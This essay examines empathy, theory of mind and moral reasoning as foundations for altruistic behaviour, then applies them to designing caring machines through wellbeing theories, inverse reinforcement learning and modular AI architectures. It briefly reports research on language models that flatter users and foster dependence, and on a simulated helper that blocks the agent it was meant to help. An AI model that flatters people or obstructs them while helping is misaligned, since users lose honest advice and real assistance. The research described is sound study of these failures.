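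Cialdini and colleagues also criticized Batson's method of ruling out one selfish motive at a time. Guilt might explain helping in one experiment and sadness in another, so excluding sadness from the first and guilt from the second would not rule out self-interest in either. This objection is fair, but it becomes less plausible as the experiments accumulate, because a different selfish motive would have to be at work each time, and always one that the experiment did not test for.

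The oneness results are hard to interpret. The students said what they would do in an imagined situation. They also knew their sisters better than the near strangers, and feeling at one with them was only one of many differences. They may have felt close to their sisters because they cared about them. In 1997, Batson and his colleagues ran experiments in which participants felt empathy for a stranger in need, and found that a merging of self and other did not explain the helping.

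Even if oneness motivates the help, the help may not be selfish. Cialdini and his colleagues say that people do not confuse their own bodies or circumstances with someone else's. A student whose sister loses her flat knows that her sister is the one with nowhere to sleep, and she can want her sister to be safe for her sister's sake even if she thinks of the two of them as "us". Her help would be selfish if she wanted only to preserve her sense of who she is, but high ratings of oneness don't show that this is her motive.

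### Whether anything but empathy could motivate altruism

Batson's experiments make it likely that concern is often sufficient to motivate altruistic help, but they do not show that it is necessary. According to Nichols, nearly a third of participants in the low-empathy conditions helped even when they could easily leave, and others may have wanted to help but not enough to accept electric shocks.

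The third premise is also ambiguous. In Batson's "empathy-altruism hypothesis", "empathy" means empathic concern, not sharing someone's feelings. If the premise is about sharing feelings, or affective empathy, it is probably false. The unconscious patient has no feelings for the doctor to share, and Walter does not share Wendy's.

Nichols leaves open whether his mechanism produces a distinctive emotion of concern or a sadness that resembles the other person's. Nancy Eisenberg and Richard Fabes showed preschoolers a film about injured children in hospital, then let them choose between packing crayons for those children and playing with attractive toys. Children whose heart rates slowed during the film, which the researchers took as a sign of sympathy, helped more. But in a study of adults by Eisenberg and other colleagues, sad faces predicted helping better than concerned ones. People may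 have both reactions, and either might motivate them to help.

If "empathy" means empathic concern, the premise is almost true by definition, and a builder would learn nothing from it about how to produce an altruistic motive. It would be more useful to know whether anything other than an emotional response to someone's need can produce that motive.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2011 that empathy is a weak motive and that other emotions, such as anger and guilt, often motivate people more. Farrelly and Bennett provide some support in *Empathy leads to increased online charitable behaviour when time is the currency*. Their participants used a website that donates rice to the hungry when visitors answer quiz questions. Participants spent longer donating if the researchers had made them feel empathy, but also if the researchers had made them angry. Still, someone who is angry about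 hunger might want the hungry to eat or just want to get back at whoever let it happen. The same is true of a care assistant who is furious with a hospital for discharging the old man too early.

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares affective empathy to a spotlight that lights one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He recommends "rational compassion", in which people care about others and think carefully about how to help them, though many people read him as arguing for reason instead of emotion. He cites Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk who practised two kinds of meditation in Singer's brain scanner. Ricard found it exhausting to share people's suffering but pleasant and energizing to feel compassion for them. This evidence is weak because it comes from one very experienced monk, but it fits Singer's distinction. Bloom therefore disputes the premise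 only if "empathy" means sharing feelings.

In a 2002 article, Jeanette Kennett argued that some autistic people who find empathy difficult are still conscientious moral agents because they care about doing what reason requires. She drew on Kant's example of a philanthropist so overwhelmed by his own troubles that other people's needs no longer move him. He helps them anyway because he thinks it is his duty.

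Critics have questioned whether a sense of duty can motivate people without emotion, and whether autistic people are good evidence that it can. Victoria McGeer replied to Kennett that autistic people's moral commitments have emotional sources too, such as a strong need for order. The research on alexithymia also suggests that autistic people differ widely in how readily they feel for others. A defender of empathy could add that most people learn their duties as children, partly by seeing how they have hurt someone. Empathy might then be necessary for acquiring a sense of duty but not for acting on it later.

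Kant's philanthropist also raises the question of whether acting from duty is altruistic. Batson and Shaw (1991) argue in *Evidence for Altruism* that people have several prosocial motives, and wanting to uphold a principle is presumably distinct from altruism. If the philanthropist helps only to fulfil his duty, he isn't an altruist in Batson's sense. But he might accept a duty to make other people's welfare one of his own goals, and come to want it for their sake. Batson's definition doesn't require that desire to have begun with a feeling.

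Duty might also motivate altruism, but the evidence doesn't show that anyone has acted altruistically from duty alone. People who act on principle usually have normal feelings as well.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

If empathy is important for demanding altruism, it should be unusually strong in people who donate a kidney to a stranger. Donors undergo surgery and usually get nothing in return. In 2014, Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 such donors with 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala on average, and it responded more strongly to photographs of frightened faces. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the opposite pattern.

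In 2017, Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues studied how much money people would give up to benefit someone else. Most people give up less for an acquaintance than for a friend, and even less for a stranger. Among people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, generosity fell much less steeply. This suggests that these donors value strangers' welfare more than most people do, but not that empathy is the reason.

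*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, 119 effective altruists and 176 people from the general population. Effective altruists are members of a movement that uses evidence to find the most beneficial ways of helping. They reported giving away 16 per cent of their income on average, compared with 10 per cent for organ donors and 4 per cent for the general population. Effective altruists and organ donors also each reported volunteering more than twice as much as the general population.

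The organ donors scored higher than the general population on empathic concern and lower on psychopathic traits, and had less trouble identifying their own emotions. The effective altruists did not differ significantly from the general population on any of these measures and were worse at recognizing emotions in written statements. But they enjoyed difficult thinking more and did better on problems where the obvious answer is wrong.

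The effective altruists had roughly ordinary levels of concern, so their difference from the organ donors doesn't show that they came to altruism through reason alone. Within the effective altruist group, people who scored higher on the researchers' combined measure of empathy gave more to effective charities in a laboratory task, even after the researchers accounted for reasoning ability. So did people who scored higher on reasoning. Concern might give effective altruists a reason to help at all, and reasoning might then direct that concern towards people they will never meet. These findings are correlations, so they cannot show what would happen if someone lost one of the two capacities.

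The combined measure of empathy also included little about sharing feelings. It consisted of empathic concern, low psychopathic traits, and the ability to identify one's own emotions. It isn't surprising that less callous people give more. The donors' answers may also reflect how they see themselves after donating, because giving a kidney to a stranger is a good reason to think of oneself as compassionate.

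Most of these donors had probably never seen the recipient when they decided to donate a kidney. A strong reaction to frightened faces cannot by itself explain a decision to help someone they had not seen. They had to know that somebody needed a kidney, and this knowledge had to motivate them for weeks or months. That fits Nichols's account, in which the motive depends on a lasting belief about another person's condition. It also suggests that affective empathy is at most one of the things that make such a belief motivating.

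### When helping one person is unfair to others

Concern for one person can lead a helper to treat others unfairly. In 1995, Batson and three colleagues told students about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was on a charity's waiting list. After listening to an interview with her, the students could move her to the front, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed help more. Of the students asked to imagine her feelings during the interview, 73 per cent moved her up, compared with 33 per cent of those asked to remain objective.

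In another experiment in the same article, students who had favoured someone they felt empathy for agreed that this was less fair and less moral than treating people equally. They could apparently still tell what was fair, but they wanted something else more. McAuliffe's meta-analysis suggests that the 33 per cent may be artificially low, because listeners had to be told to be objective. If so, many ordinary listeners might have moved Sheri up without being encouraged to empathize.

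Moving Sheri up could be altruistic and still wrong. The students presumably wanted her to get help for her own sake, but the other children were just as ill, and the students had not heard recordings of them. Similarly, an assistant who spends the whole afternoon comforting the fallen man may leave her next client without lunch. Law and colleagues review related findings that people respond more strongly to one named victim than to an anonymous group, and that their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of people suffering.

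This doesn't show that concern has to be partial. Law and his colleagues cite studies in which people's empathic biases seem to reflect their wider social attitudes, and others in which imagining distant people's lives made participants care more about them, at least for a while. Organ donors, for example, show concern for strangers. But even a helper who cared equally about everyone on the waiting list would also need moral reasoning to decide whether the child who has waited longest should come before the one who is most ill.

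### The smallest set of functions

The prerequisite argument holds only in a much weaker form. First, a helper must be able to represent a particular individual as doing badly, or as someone for whom things could be better. Second, this representation must produce a motive to improve that individual's situation for their own sake. The motive must persist when the helper no longer perceives signs of suffering, and it should go away if the helper learns that the person is all right, even if someone else helped. A machine motivated only to stop hearing groans would fail the second condition, because it could achieve its goal by closing the door without helping the person.

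By Batson's definition, anything that performs both functions is altruistically motivated, even if only weakly. It need not share the other person's feelings, pass a false-belief test or know any moral principles. One part of a system might perform both functions, so they do not necessarily require separate components.

The claim most open to doubt is that the second function requires a feeling. Nichols assumes this, as most psychologists do, and every altruist studied so far has had feelings. In his account, the feeling turns a belief about someone's distress into a motive to help. Nobody has yet shown that another kind of state can do this, but if one could, there is no obvious reason a feeling would still be required.

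An assistant with only these two functions might not be very useful. Like the boy with the teddy bear, it could mean well and offer the old man whatever had comforted its previous client. It would want him to be better off, but it wouldn't know that he dreads hospital more than pain, or whether his hip will heal if he stays in his chair.

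## How a machine could work out what is good for someone

A care assistant whose goal is to make the old man better off still has to estimate how well his life would go if it called an ambulance, gave him painkillers, rang his daughter or left him in his chair.

Suppose W(o) is how good an outcome o would be for him. To compare actions, the assistant needs the average of W over the outcomes each action might lead to, weighted by how likely they are:

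V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × W(o)

Medical knowledge supplies many of the probabilities. Theory of mind supplies facts about the man, such as that his hip hurts and that he dreads hospital. But an assistant could know all this and still not know how many days of fear a healed hip is worth, because that depends on W.

Moral reasoning doesn't supply W either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry separates what is good for a person from what is morally good. Giving money to charity may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver. Similarly, a moral component may determine that the assistant should help the man if he agrees, without identifying what would help him.

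W also has to cover some period of time. An assistant that considers only the next week will probably leave the man in his chair. Some philosophers also think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total wellbeing.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers generally divide theories of wellbeing into three families, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Derek Parfit's 1984 definitions. Under hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would make his life happiest. Under desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. Under objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

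Suppose the man's hip is broken. An operation would mean two frightening weeks in hospital, after which he could probably walk again. Without it, he would be in pain for months. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures and pains by their intensity and duration, and by that measure the operation is probably better. But suppose a drug would keep the man drowsy and content in his chair for the rest of his life. If he would feel better on the drug than after the operation, a hedonist should prefer the drug.

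Many people find this hard to accept. The encyclopedia's entry gives a more extreme case, in which you choose between eighty years as a human and the life of an oyster that feels very slight pleasure. If Bentham is right, the oyster's life is better, provided it lasts long enough.

A desire theorist can reject the drug if the man wants to stay alert. The operation is harder to judge, because he wants both to avoid hospital and to walk in his garden next spring. Parfit's definition covers his whole life, so a strong wish this afternoon may count for less than one he will have for years. Many desire theorists also count only what he would want if he knew the facts, which makes the theory more plausible but means the assistant can't just ask him what he wants.

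An objective list might include friendship, knowledge and independence. It could count visits from a client's daughter as good for him even if he would rather be alone and never enjoys them. The difficulty is deciding who writes the list. Some philosophers argue that disabled and non-disabled people need different theories of wellbeing. If a builder put walking on the list, the assistant might underrate the life of every client who uses a wheelchair.

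In ordinary cases, relieving the man's pain is good for him under all three theories, so a builder can make a useful assistant without choosing between them. The choice matters more as machines get better at changing what people feel and want. A very persuasive assistant could talk the man out of wanting to walk again, and under a crude desire theory that would be as good for him as fixing his hip.

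### Counting the options left open

A builder could try to avoid the dispute by having the machine protect people's ability to pursue whatever they value. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained simulated helpers this way in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. The helpers never learned the goal of the agent they were helping. They earned reward for increasing the number of future states that agent could reach, because having more options is useful for most goals.

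The simplest measure is the number of different states the leader could reach within n steps. This treats a state the leader will almost certainly never enter the same as one it enters half the time. A second measure, entropy, corrects for that:

H = −Σ P(s) × log P(s)

P(s) is the probability that the leader ends up in state s. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely states give an entropy of 1, while two states with probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent give only 0.08. A third measure takes less computation because it applies the same formula to the leader's next action.

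In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps learned to stand on the switch, although nobody had rewarded them for the apple. In a foraging game, the leader's options were a good guide to its success. With a partner that acted at random, the leader had 19 per cent of the maximum score for immediate options and earned 4 per cent of the possible reward. With a cooperative partner, these figures rose to 55 and 94 per cent.

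The researchers also found a case in which the helper did harm. They left the door open and put the apple at the end of a narrow corridor, where the leader could get it without help. Some helpers with a short look-ahead stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have few places to go in a dead end. An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, did no better. The researchers tried it with three look-aheads. Its helper opened the door when it was shut only if it looked three steps ahead, and with that look-ahead it also blocked the corridor.

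People often choose to limit their options, for example by marrying or by staying in a small house they love. The look-ahead also matters, because the builder's choice of n largely decides what the assistant will recommend for the old man. He has more options at home than on a ward over the next week, but an untreated fracture may leave him far fewer over the next year.

### Set points and stated preferences

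A set point is a value that a body needs to stay near, such as a temperature of about 37°C. Several experiments with simulated agents measure how another agent is doing by its distance from its set points. If x is the current value of a bodily variable, x* its set point and w its importance, the goal is to maximize −Σ w(x − x*)², which is highest when every variable is at its set point.

This is a reasonable measure for someone who is starving or freezing, but recovery often requires discomfort. After a hip operation, physiotherapy hurts and raises the heart rate. An assistant that kept the man's pain and pulse as close as possible to their set points would leave him in bed, where his muscles would waste.

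Developers of language models often rely on stated preferences instead. People compare two answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores two points higher than B, the predicted probability that someone prefers A is 88 per cent. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

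People may prefer an answer that is bad for them. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would presumably make it more flattering.

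Some evaluations therefore try to measure users' wellbeing more directly. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard and colleagues, 2025) graded the answers of 28 language models on seven aspects of a good life, including health, close relationships, money, meaning, and faith. The best overall score was 72 out of 100. The seven aspects amount to an objective list, and a contented atheist might not consider a low score for faith a fault. The test also grades only the answers, so it can't show whether people who read them were better off afterwards.

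Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Four weeks is also a short time to judge effects on someone's life. Still, a study like this measures what happens to users, which their ratings of individual answers cannot do.

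### Inferring what someone values from what they do

If people's ratings are unreliable, a machine might learn more from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns rewards to situations or actions, and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make sense of it. If a woman walks past two cafés every morning to reach a third, the method will assign the third a higher reward.

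A helper can then choose the actions that maximize its estimate of a person's total future reward, E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)], where R(sₜ) is the person's estimated reward at time t and γ, a number below one, gives later rewards less weight. Joshua Hewson's proposed kindness objective also has a machine increase another individual's estimated reward. This can harm a man who smokes every hour and wishes he could stop, because a helper that takes his behaviour as evidence of what he values may keep him well supplied with cigarettes.

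Even when a person is perfectly rational, their behaviour isn't enough to show which reward function they have. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified the central difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, since someone who values nothing has no reason to act differently. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin.

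Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, offer a solution for agents that also gain from varying their choices. Such an agent sometimes takes its second-best action, and how often it does so is evidence of how much worse that action is. The method still assumes the observer knows how the agent turns its values into choices.

Nobody knows this for real people, who forget things, panic and hold false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a person's reward function R into behaviour a planner, p. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour. Here are some that would keep the old man in his chair:

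| What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| His chair more than a working hip | Rationally |
| A working hip more than his chair | Rationally, except when he is frightened |
| Going to hospital | By always doing the opposite of what he values |
| Nothing | By staying put whatever he values |

Watching him for longer won't settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann find that the problem remains even when the observer can already predict everything he will do. Whatever policy a helper then follows, there is some reward function for which that policy's loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could cause.

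Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here. If a planner and a reward function explain the man's behaviour, negating both gives another pair that also explains it, and a program describing that pair needs only a few extra symbols. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that he values doing exactly what he does at every moment. A realistic explanation must also specify when he panics and how badly, which takes more information.

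They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what mistakes they make, which it can't derive from behaviour alone. Asking the man to assess his own values would provide some evidence, but even the order of the questions can change people's answers.

People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions, and a builder can give a machine some of them. For example, the machine could assume that people who groan usually want the pain to stop. This should work well in many ordinary cases. But part of the machine's account of what is good for the man then comes from the builder, and better predictions of his behaviour can't show whether that part is right.

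*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. It proposes that a machine infer another agent's model of the world, which in its framework includes the agent's preferences, and act to fulfil those preferences. It also sketches a cautious version that tries to minimize the other agent's ill-being. Either version would have to distinguish what the old man wants from what he does out of fear.

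### Learning altruism from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues at the University of Washington used inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines how much people help each other. They recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had suggested that Latino Americans tend to put more emphasis on the group's welfare.

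Participants played an online game in which two chefs each earned points by making onion soup. In the first round, the participant's onions were close to the stove and the other chef's were far away. The other chef, secretly a computer program, called for help whenever it was empty-handed and passed a bridge between the kitchens. Participants could put an onion on the bridge, but this took time they could have spent on their own soup.

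Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the groups overlapped a great deal. The two groups did not differ significantly in the third round. Before that round, the participants swapped sides, and the program helped half of them. Those it helped then shared about twice as many onions as they had at first, so one minute of being helped affected people's generosity too.

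The researchers inferred a reward function from each group's play. Both functions gave a high value to onions in the player's own pot, but the Latino players' function gave a higher value to an onion on the bridge or in the other chef's hands. Agents with these functions reproduced the difference between the groups, including in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

In a harder test, the agents handled money instead of working in a kitchen. At each step, the agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent, while both had unpredictable expenses. The agent trained on Latino players gave more often than the one trained on White players. However, the researchers had decided by hand that "other agent has onion" should become "other agent has the resource". They also had not tested whether Latino and White people play the money game differently, so the agents' behaviour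 is a prediction about people that may be wrong. Andrew Meltzoff, one of the researchers, calls the work a "proof of concept" in Joseph (2025), *Can Machines Learn Morality?*.

The study shows that a machine can learn how generous a group of people is in a simple game. The machine did not have to work out what was good for anyone, because the designers had made sure that the other chef needed onions. The study is also a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the researchers measured only behaviour and the algorithm could not distinguish a participant who never noticed the call for help from one who ignored it.

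The inferred rewards also combine what players want for themselves with what they do for others. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger chooses the operation, but that doesn't show that losing a kidney is good for her. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tries to estimate the two separately. In its simulated kitchen, one chef gains from cooking, another from delivering and a third from both, and some obstruct their colleagues out of hostility. An observer who ignored the hostility might conclude that a chef blocking the cooking pot enjoys standing there. A machine that separates a chef's own rewards from his attitude to others can help him cook without helping him obstruct them.

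### Other people's claims and a refusal

Even a perfect estimate of what is good for the old man would leave some questions for moral reasoning. Suppose an hour of the assistant's time would improve his afternoon by five points and its next client's by three. If only the total matters, as utilitarians think, the assistant should stay with him. But the next client may be much worse off to begin with, or the assistant may have promised to bring her lunch. The wellbeing component can supply the numbers, but it shouldn't adjust them to make the allocation fair, because the assistant would then be wrong about how much each client would benefit.

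Suppose the assistant estimates that going to hospital would be better for the man than staying at home, but he refuses. His refusal is evidence about what is good for him, because he may know something about himself that the assistant doesn't. Being carried out while he protests would also be bad for him, so the assistant should lower its estimate of how good it would be to take him to hospital against his will. But if the refusal counts only in these two ways, a large enough medical benefit will always outweigh it, and the assistant will call the ambulance crew in.

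A builder who thinks people have a right to refuse treatment must therefore represent the refusal outside W. The simplest way is to remove forced treatment from the list of permitted actions, then have the assistant choose the remaining action that is best for him. It could explain what the operation involves, ask what frightens him about hospital, or offer to find a doctor who will visit. Moral reasoning would still be needed to determine whether a refusal is binding, for example when he is confused after a stroke.

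## Designs that give each capacity its own component

An assistant could use one component to estimate what is good for the old man and another to decide whether his refusal is binding. Several researchers have designed systems that divide the work of helping further. The boundaries between components differ from system to system, and most of the systems leave out at least one of empathy, theory of mind and moral reasoning.

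Yu, Morri and Eliott (2021), in *EDA, An Empathy-Driven Computational Architecture*, planned an agent with separate components for empathy, moral intuition and moral reasoning. The design extended MultiA, an earlier system whose agents represented emotions as variables. A MultiA agent estimated another agent's situation, projected its own emotions onto it, and calculated an "empathy coefficient" that affected how it weighed its goals. Its empathy was greater for partners who had brought it rewards, so a care assistant built this way might become less empathetic toward a client who kept refusing help. In 2021 the three new components had not yet been built and appeared in a diagram as boxes with a question mark. The researchers had tested only basic emotions, such as fear and anger, in simulated agents that could either cooperate or defect.

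### A predictor that earns no reward

The kindness objective in Joshua Hewson's *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) has a machine increase other people's reward, which requires predicting how they will react. In the simpler of his two proposals, a language model makes this prediction itself. The model replies to someone, then writes that person's next message. It then switches the names on the messages, so that it takes the person's place in the conversation, and learns from the reward it would have received there.

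Hewson points out that this assumes people want what the model wants, as the boy with the teddy bear assumed that his friend wanted one. Part of the imagined reward comes from the ratings that developers use to train the model's own answers. A polite "I'm fine, thank you" would probably get a good rating, so the model might learn to treat the old man's denial as a success. Hewson suspects that training on such ratings also makes the model worse at taking another person's perspective. He suggests that the model learn about other people using weights that are as separate as possible from those behind its own behaviour.

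His longer proposal tries to do this inside a single transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, divides the network's heads into three groups:

- Prediction heads predict the next word or piece of a word. They learn only from their errors. The model can feed their output back to itself as a simulation, but never sends it to a user.
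- Behaviour heads produce what the model actually says. They learn from both reward and error.
- Perception heads process the input for the other two groups, and learn from the training of both.

The prediction heads learn from all the ordinary text the model reads, while the behaviour heads learn only from passages that earn positive reward, and learn more from those that earn more. If the text includes a fraudster's emails, the model should therefore get better at predicting fraudsters without picking up their habits. Next, the behaviour heads go through reinforcement learning while the prediction heads learn to predict the behaviour heads' output. The model then practises other people's side of conversations, with the names switched. In the last step, it replies to someone, predicts their response, and adjusts its behaviour heads according to the reward it expects that person to get.

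The full objective covers everyone the machine knows of. It maximizes

Σⱼ E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ Rⱼ(aⱼₖ)]

where aⱼₖ is what person j does at time k, Rⱼ is the reward they get from it, t is the present, and γ gives later rewards less weight. Adding up everyone's rewards is the utilitarian way of dividing the assistant's time between clients, whatever it has promised them. The design has no separate component for moral reasoning that could object. Hewson acknowledges that his approach would make a model follow its instructions less closely and would need new ethical guardrails.

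He did not test the design or specify its most important step, which is how the machine would infer other people's rewards. He mentioned inverse reinforcement learning as a possible source of methods and assumed for the time being that people's rewards resemble the machine's own. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine needs some assumption of this kind, but this one seems badly suited to a machine that lacks a human body and human fears.

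### A world model and a cost module

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a more general design in the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its world model predicts what would happen after a sequence of actions, and a cost module scores how bad each predicted situation is. The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total score, carries out the first action and plans again. The world model learns by predicting what the machine will observe, not from reward.

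The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost consists of built-in drives that do not change with learning, and LeCun hoped this would stop the machine's behaviour from drifting. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so that the machine can take account of costs further ahead than it can plan. A configurator sets up all these components for each task and can change the weight of each cost.

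In 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI something like a mother's instincts towards her baby. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had proposed for years. He said designers should build in two main guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

The division fits Nichols's account of altruism well. The world model would supply the belief that someone is in distress, and the cost module would make that belief affect what the system does. To produce concern rather than just something like personal distress, the cost would have to depend on the person's estimated condition even when they were out of sight.

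A fixed formula for empathy is difficult to build in advance because it would have to find the pattern in the world model that represents a person in pain. The world model learns its own way of representing people, so nobody knows beforehand which pattern that will be. The designers could instead train a network to recognize suffering, but then part of the drive would be learned rather than fixed, and it could be wrong, like anything learned from examples.

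### Experts within one network

Researchers have built and tested narrower designs. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made four copies of each layer in trained language models. They intended the copies to become "experts" in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, modelled on four networks in the human brain. At every layer, a small component called a router sends each word or piece of a word to one of the four copies.

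The system was trained in three stages, each time to predict the next piece of text. The first stage used 3,055 worked answers in which another language model had labelled every sentence with the expert that should handle it, and each expert learned from its own sentences. The second froze the experts and trained only the routers. The third trained everything together on about 939,000 other examples without labels. The experts largely kept their specialities through this last stage, although it made up most of the training.

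When the researchers disabled the logic expert, the models did much worse at mathematics. Disabling the social expert made them slightly better at mathematics, perhaps because the router had been sending that expert some material it handled badly. Disabling the language expert hurt performance on every test. Performance on some tests of general reasoning depended on several experts.

These results show that the models could do sums without the social expert, but they are much weaker evidence that the social expert performs theory of mind. The researchers also used a method from neuroscience to find units that respond more strongly to passages about mental states than to similar passages about something else. The equivalent test for logic picked out the logic expert, but the theory-of-mind test was poor at picking out the social expert. It did better in the larger model. The theory-of-mind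 test used only 10 pairs of passages, compared with 100 for logic, so the test may be at fault. How strongly the router favored the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence concerned mental states. The social expert therefore apparently receives the right material, but it is less clear how it processes that material.

The largest of these models had three billion connection weights, far fewer than leading systems have. Many large language models also contain components called experts, but developers usually let training determine what each one does. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examined a model with 128 experts at each routed layer and found that a causal test did not support most of their apparent modularity. Specialities may therefore need deliberate training like that used by AlKhamissi and colleagues.

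Even a perfect social expert would supply only theory of mind. The researchers could make their models' answers more social by leaving only that expert active, but this changes the content and style of the answers without giving the model any stake in how the man's afternoon turns out.

### Passing a case from one agent to the next

*MetaMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three agents. Each agent is a set of written instructions to an existing language model, such as GPT-4, rather than a separately trained network, so the agents are separate processes that can share all their weights.

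The theory-of-mind agent receives the user's message, the earlier conversation, and a memory of the user's preferences and past emotions. It writes several guesses about the user's mental state and labels each as a belief, desire, intention, emotion or thought.

The moral agent receives these guesses and a set of rules about culture, ethics and social roles. It rewrites each guess to fit the rules, then chooses the guess h with the highest value of

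λP(h | context) + (1 − λ) log[P(h | context) / P(h)]

The first term is higher for guesses that are likely given the conversation, and the second is higher for guesses that the conversation makes much more likely than they would otherwise be. Suppose "he is tired" has a probability of 0.6 in this conversation and 0.5 in general. Suppose also that "he is hiding a painful hip because he fears hospital" has a probability of 0.3 here and 0.01 in general. If λ is 0.5, the first guess scores about 0.4 and the second about 1.9. The formula can therefore score a specific, informative guess higher than a safe one.

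The response agent writes a reply using the chosen guess, the user's message and the memory. It then scores the reply for empathy (how well it suits the user's apparent emotional state) and for coherence with the conversation and the guess. If the score is too low, it can write another reply.

The system has a component for moral reasoning, the moral agent, but uses it partly to revise its theory of mind. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the first agent infers that someone at work may have romantic feelings for a colleague, and the moral agent reinterprets this as professional admiration on the grounds that romance is inappropriate at work. People do fall in love with their colleagues, though, and a rule about how they should behave at work is a reason to respond tactfully, not evidence about what someone feels.

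Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested it on questions about social situations and on simulated tasks, such as making an appointment or asking for help:

| Average score | Social questions | Simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.5 | 73.9 |
| Without structured reasoning about mental states | 77.9 | 68.3 |
| Without the moral agent | 76.7 | 70.5 |
| Without the check on the reply | 79.1 | 57.8 |
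| Without the memory | 75.4 | 63.9 |

They conclude that no component should be left out. Every removal lowered the average scores, but not in the pattern one would expect if each agent supplied the capacity it is named after. The full system scored 90.1 on a test of false beliefs, the classic measure of theory of mind. It scored 88.9 without the reasoning about mental states and 88.1 without the moral agent. Removing the moral agent lowered scores more on all eight kinds of social question, while removing the reasoning about mental states lowered them more on all six kinds of simulated task. Which removal hurt more seems to depend on the type of test, not on whether a problem involves minds or norms.

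GPT-4 can already infer mental states without a separate agent, which probably explains why the system did so well with that stage removed. Each stage also adds another round of reasoning about the problem, and some of the benefit may come from that extra reasoning, whatever the stage is about.

### How an early mistake gets through

Suppose the old man's assistant works like MetaMind and receives only words. He says, "I'm fine, I just want to sit here." The assistant's memory contains a note that he is independent and dislikes fuss.

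The theory-of-mind agent suggests that he is tired, that he wants some privacy, or that he is embarrassed about needing a carer. None of these guesses is that he is in pain, although he has a broken hip. The moral agent applies a sensible rule about respecting clients' choices and selects the second guess, which it rewrites as "he is exercising his right to rest undisturbed". The response agent offers to leave some tea by his chair and come back tomorrow, then checks that this reply suits a man who wants privacy and fits the chosen guess. The reply passes both checks, so the assistant leaves him without help for his hip.

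The later steps worked as intended. It is right to respect a tired man's wish for privacy, and the reply was kind. The final check compared the reply with the mistaken guess, so it could not catch the mistake. The response agent saw the man's original words, but they also supported the guess.

The mistake may also outlast the visit, because the memory could now record that he likes to be left alone when he says he is fine. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) adapts MetaMind to longer conversations by carrying its picture of the user from one turn to the next and updating it. This gives the system more chances to notice an error, but an early misreading may affect how it interprets everything the user says later. The adaptation calls the moral agent's output a "validated user belief", but comparing a guess with social norms cannot show that it is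 true.

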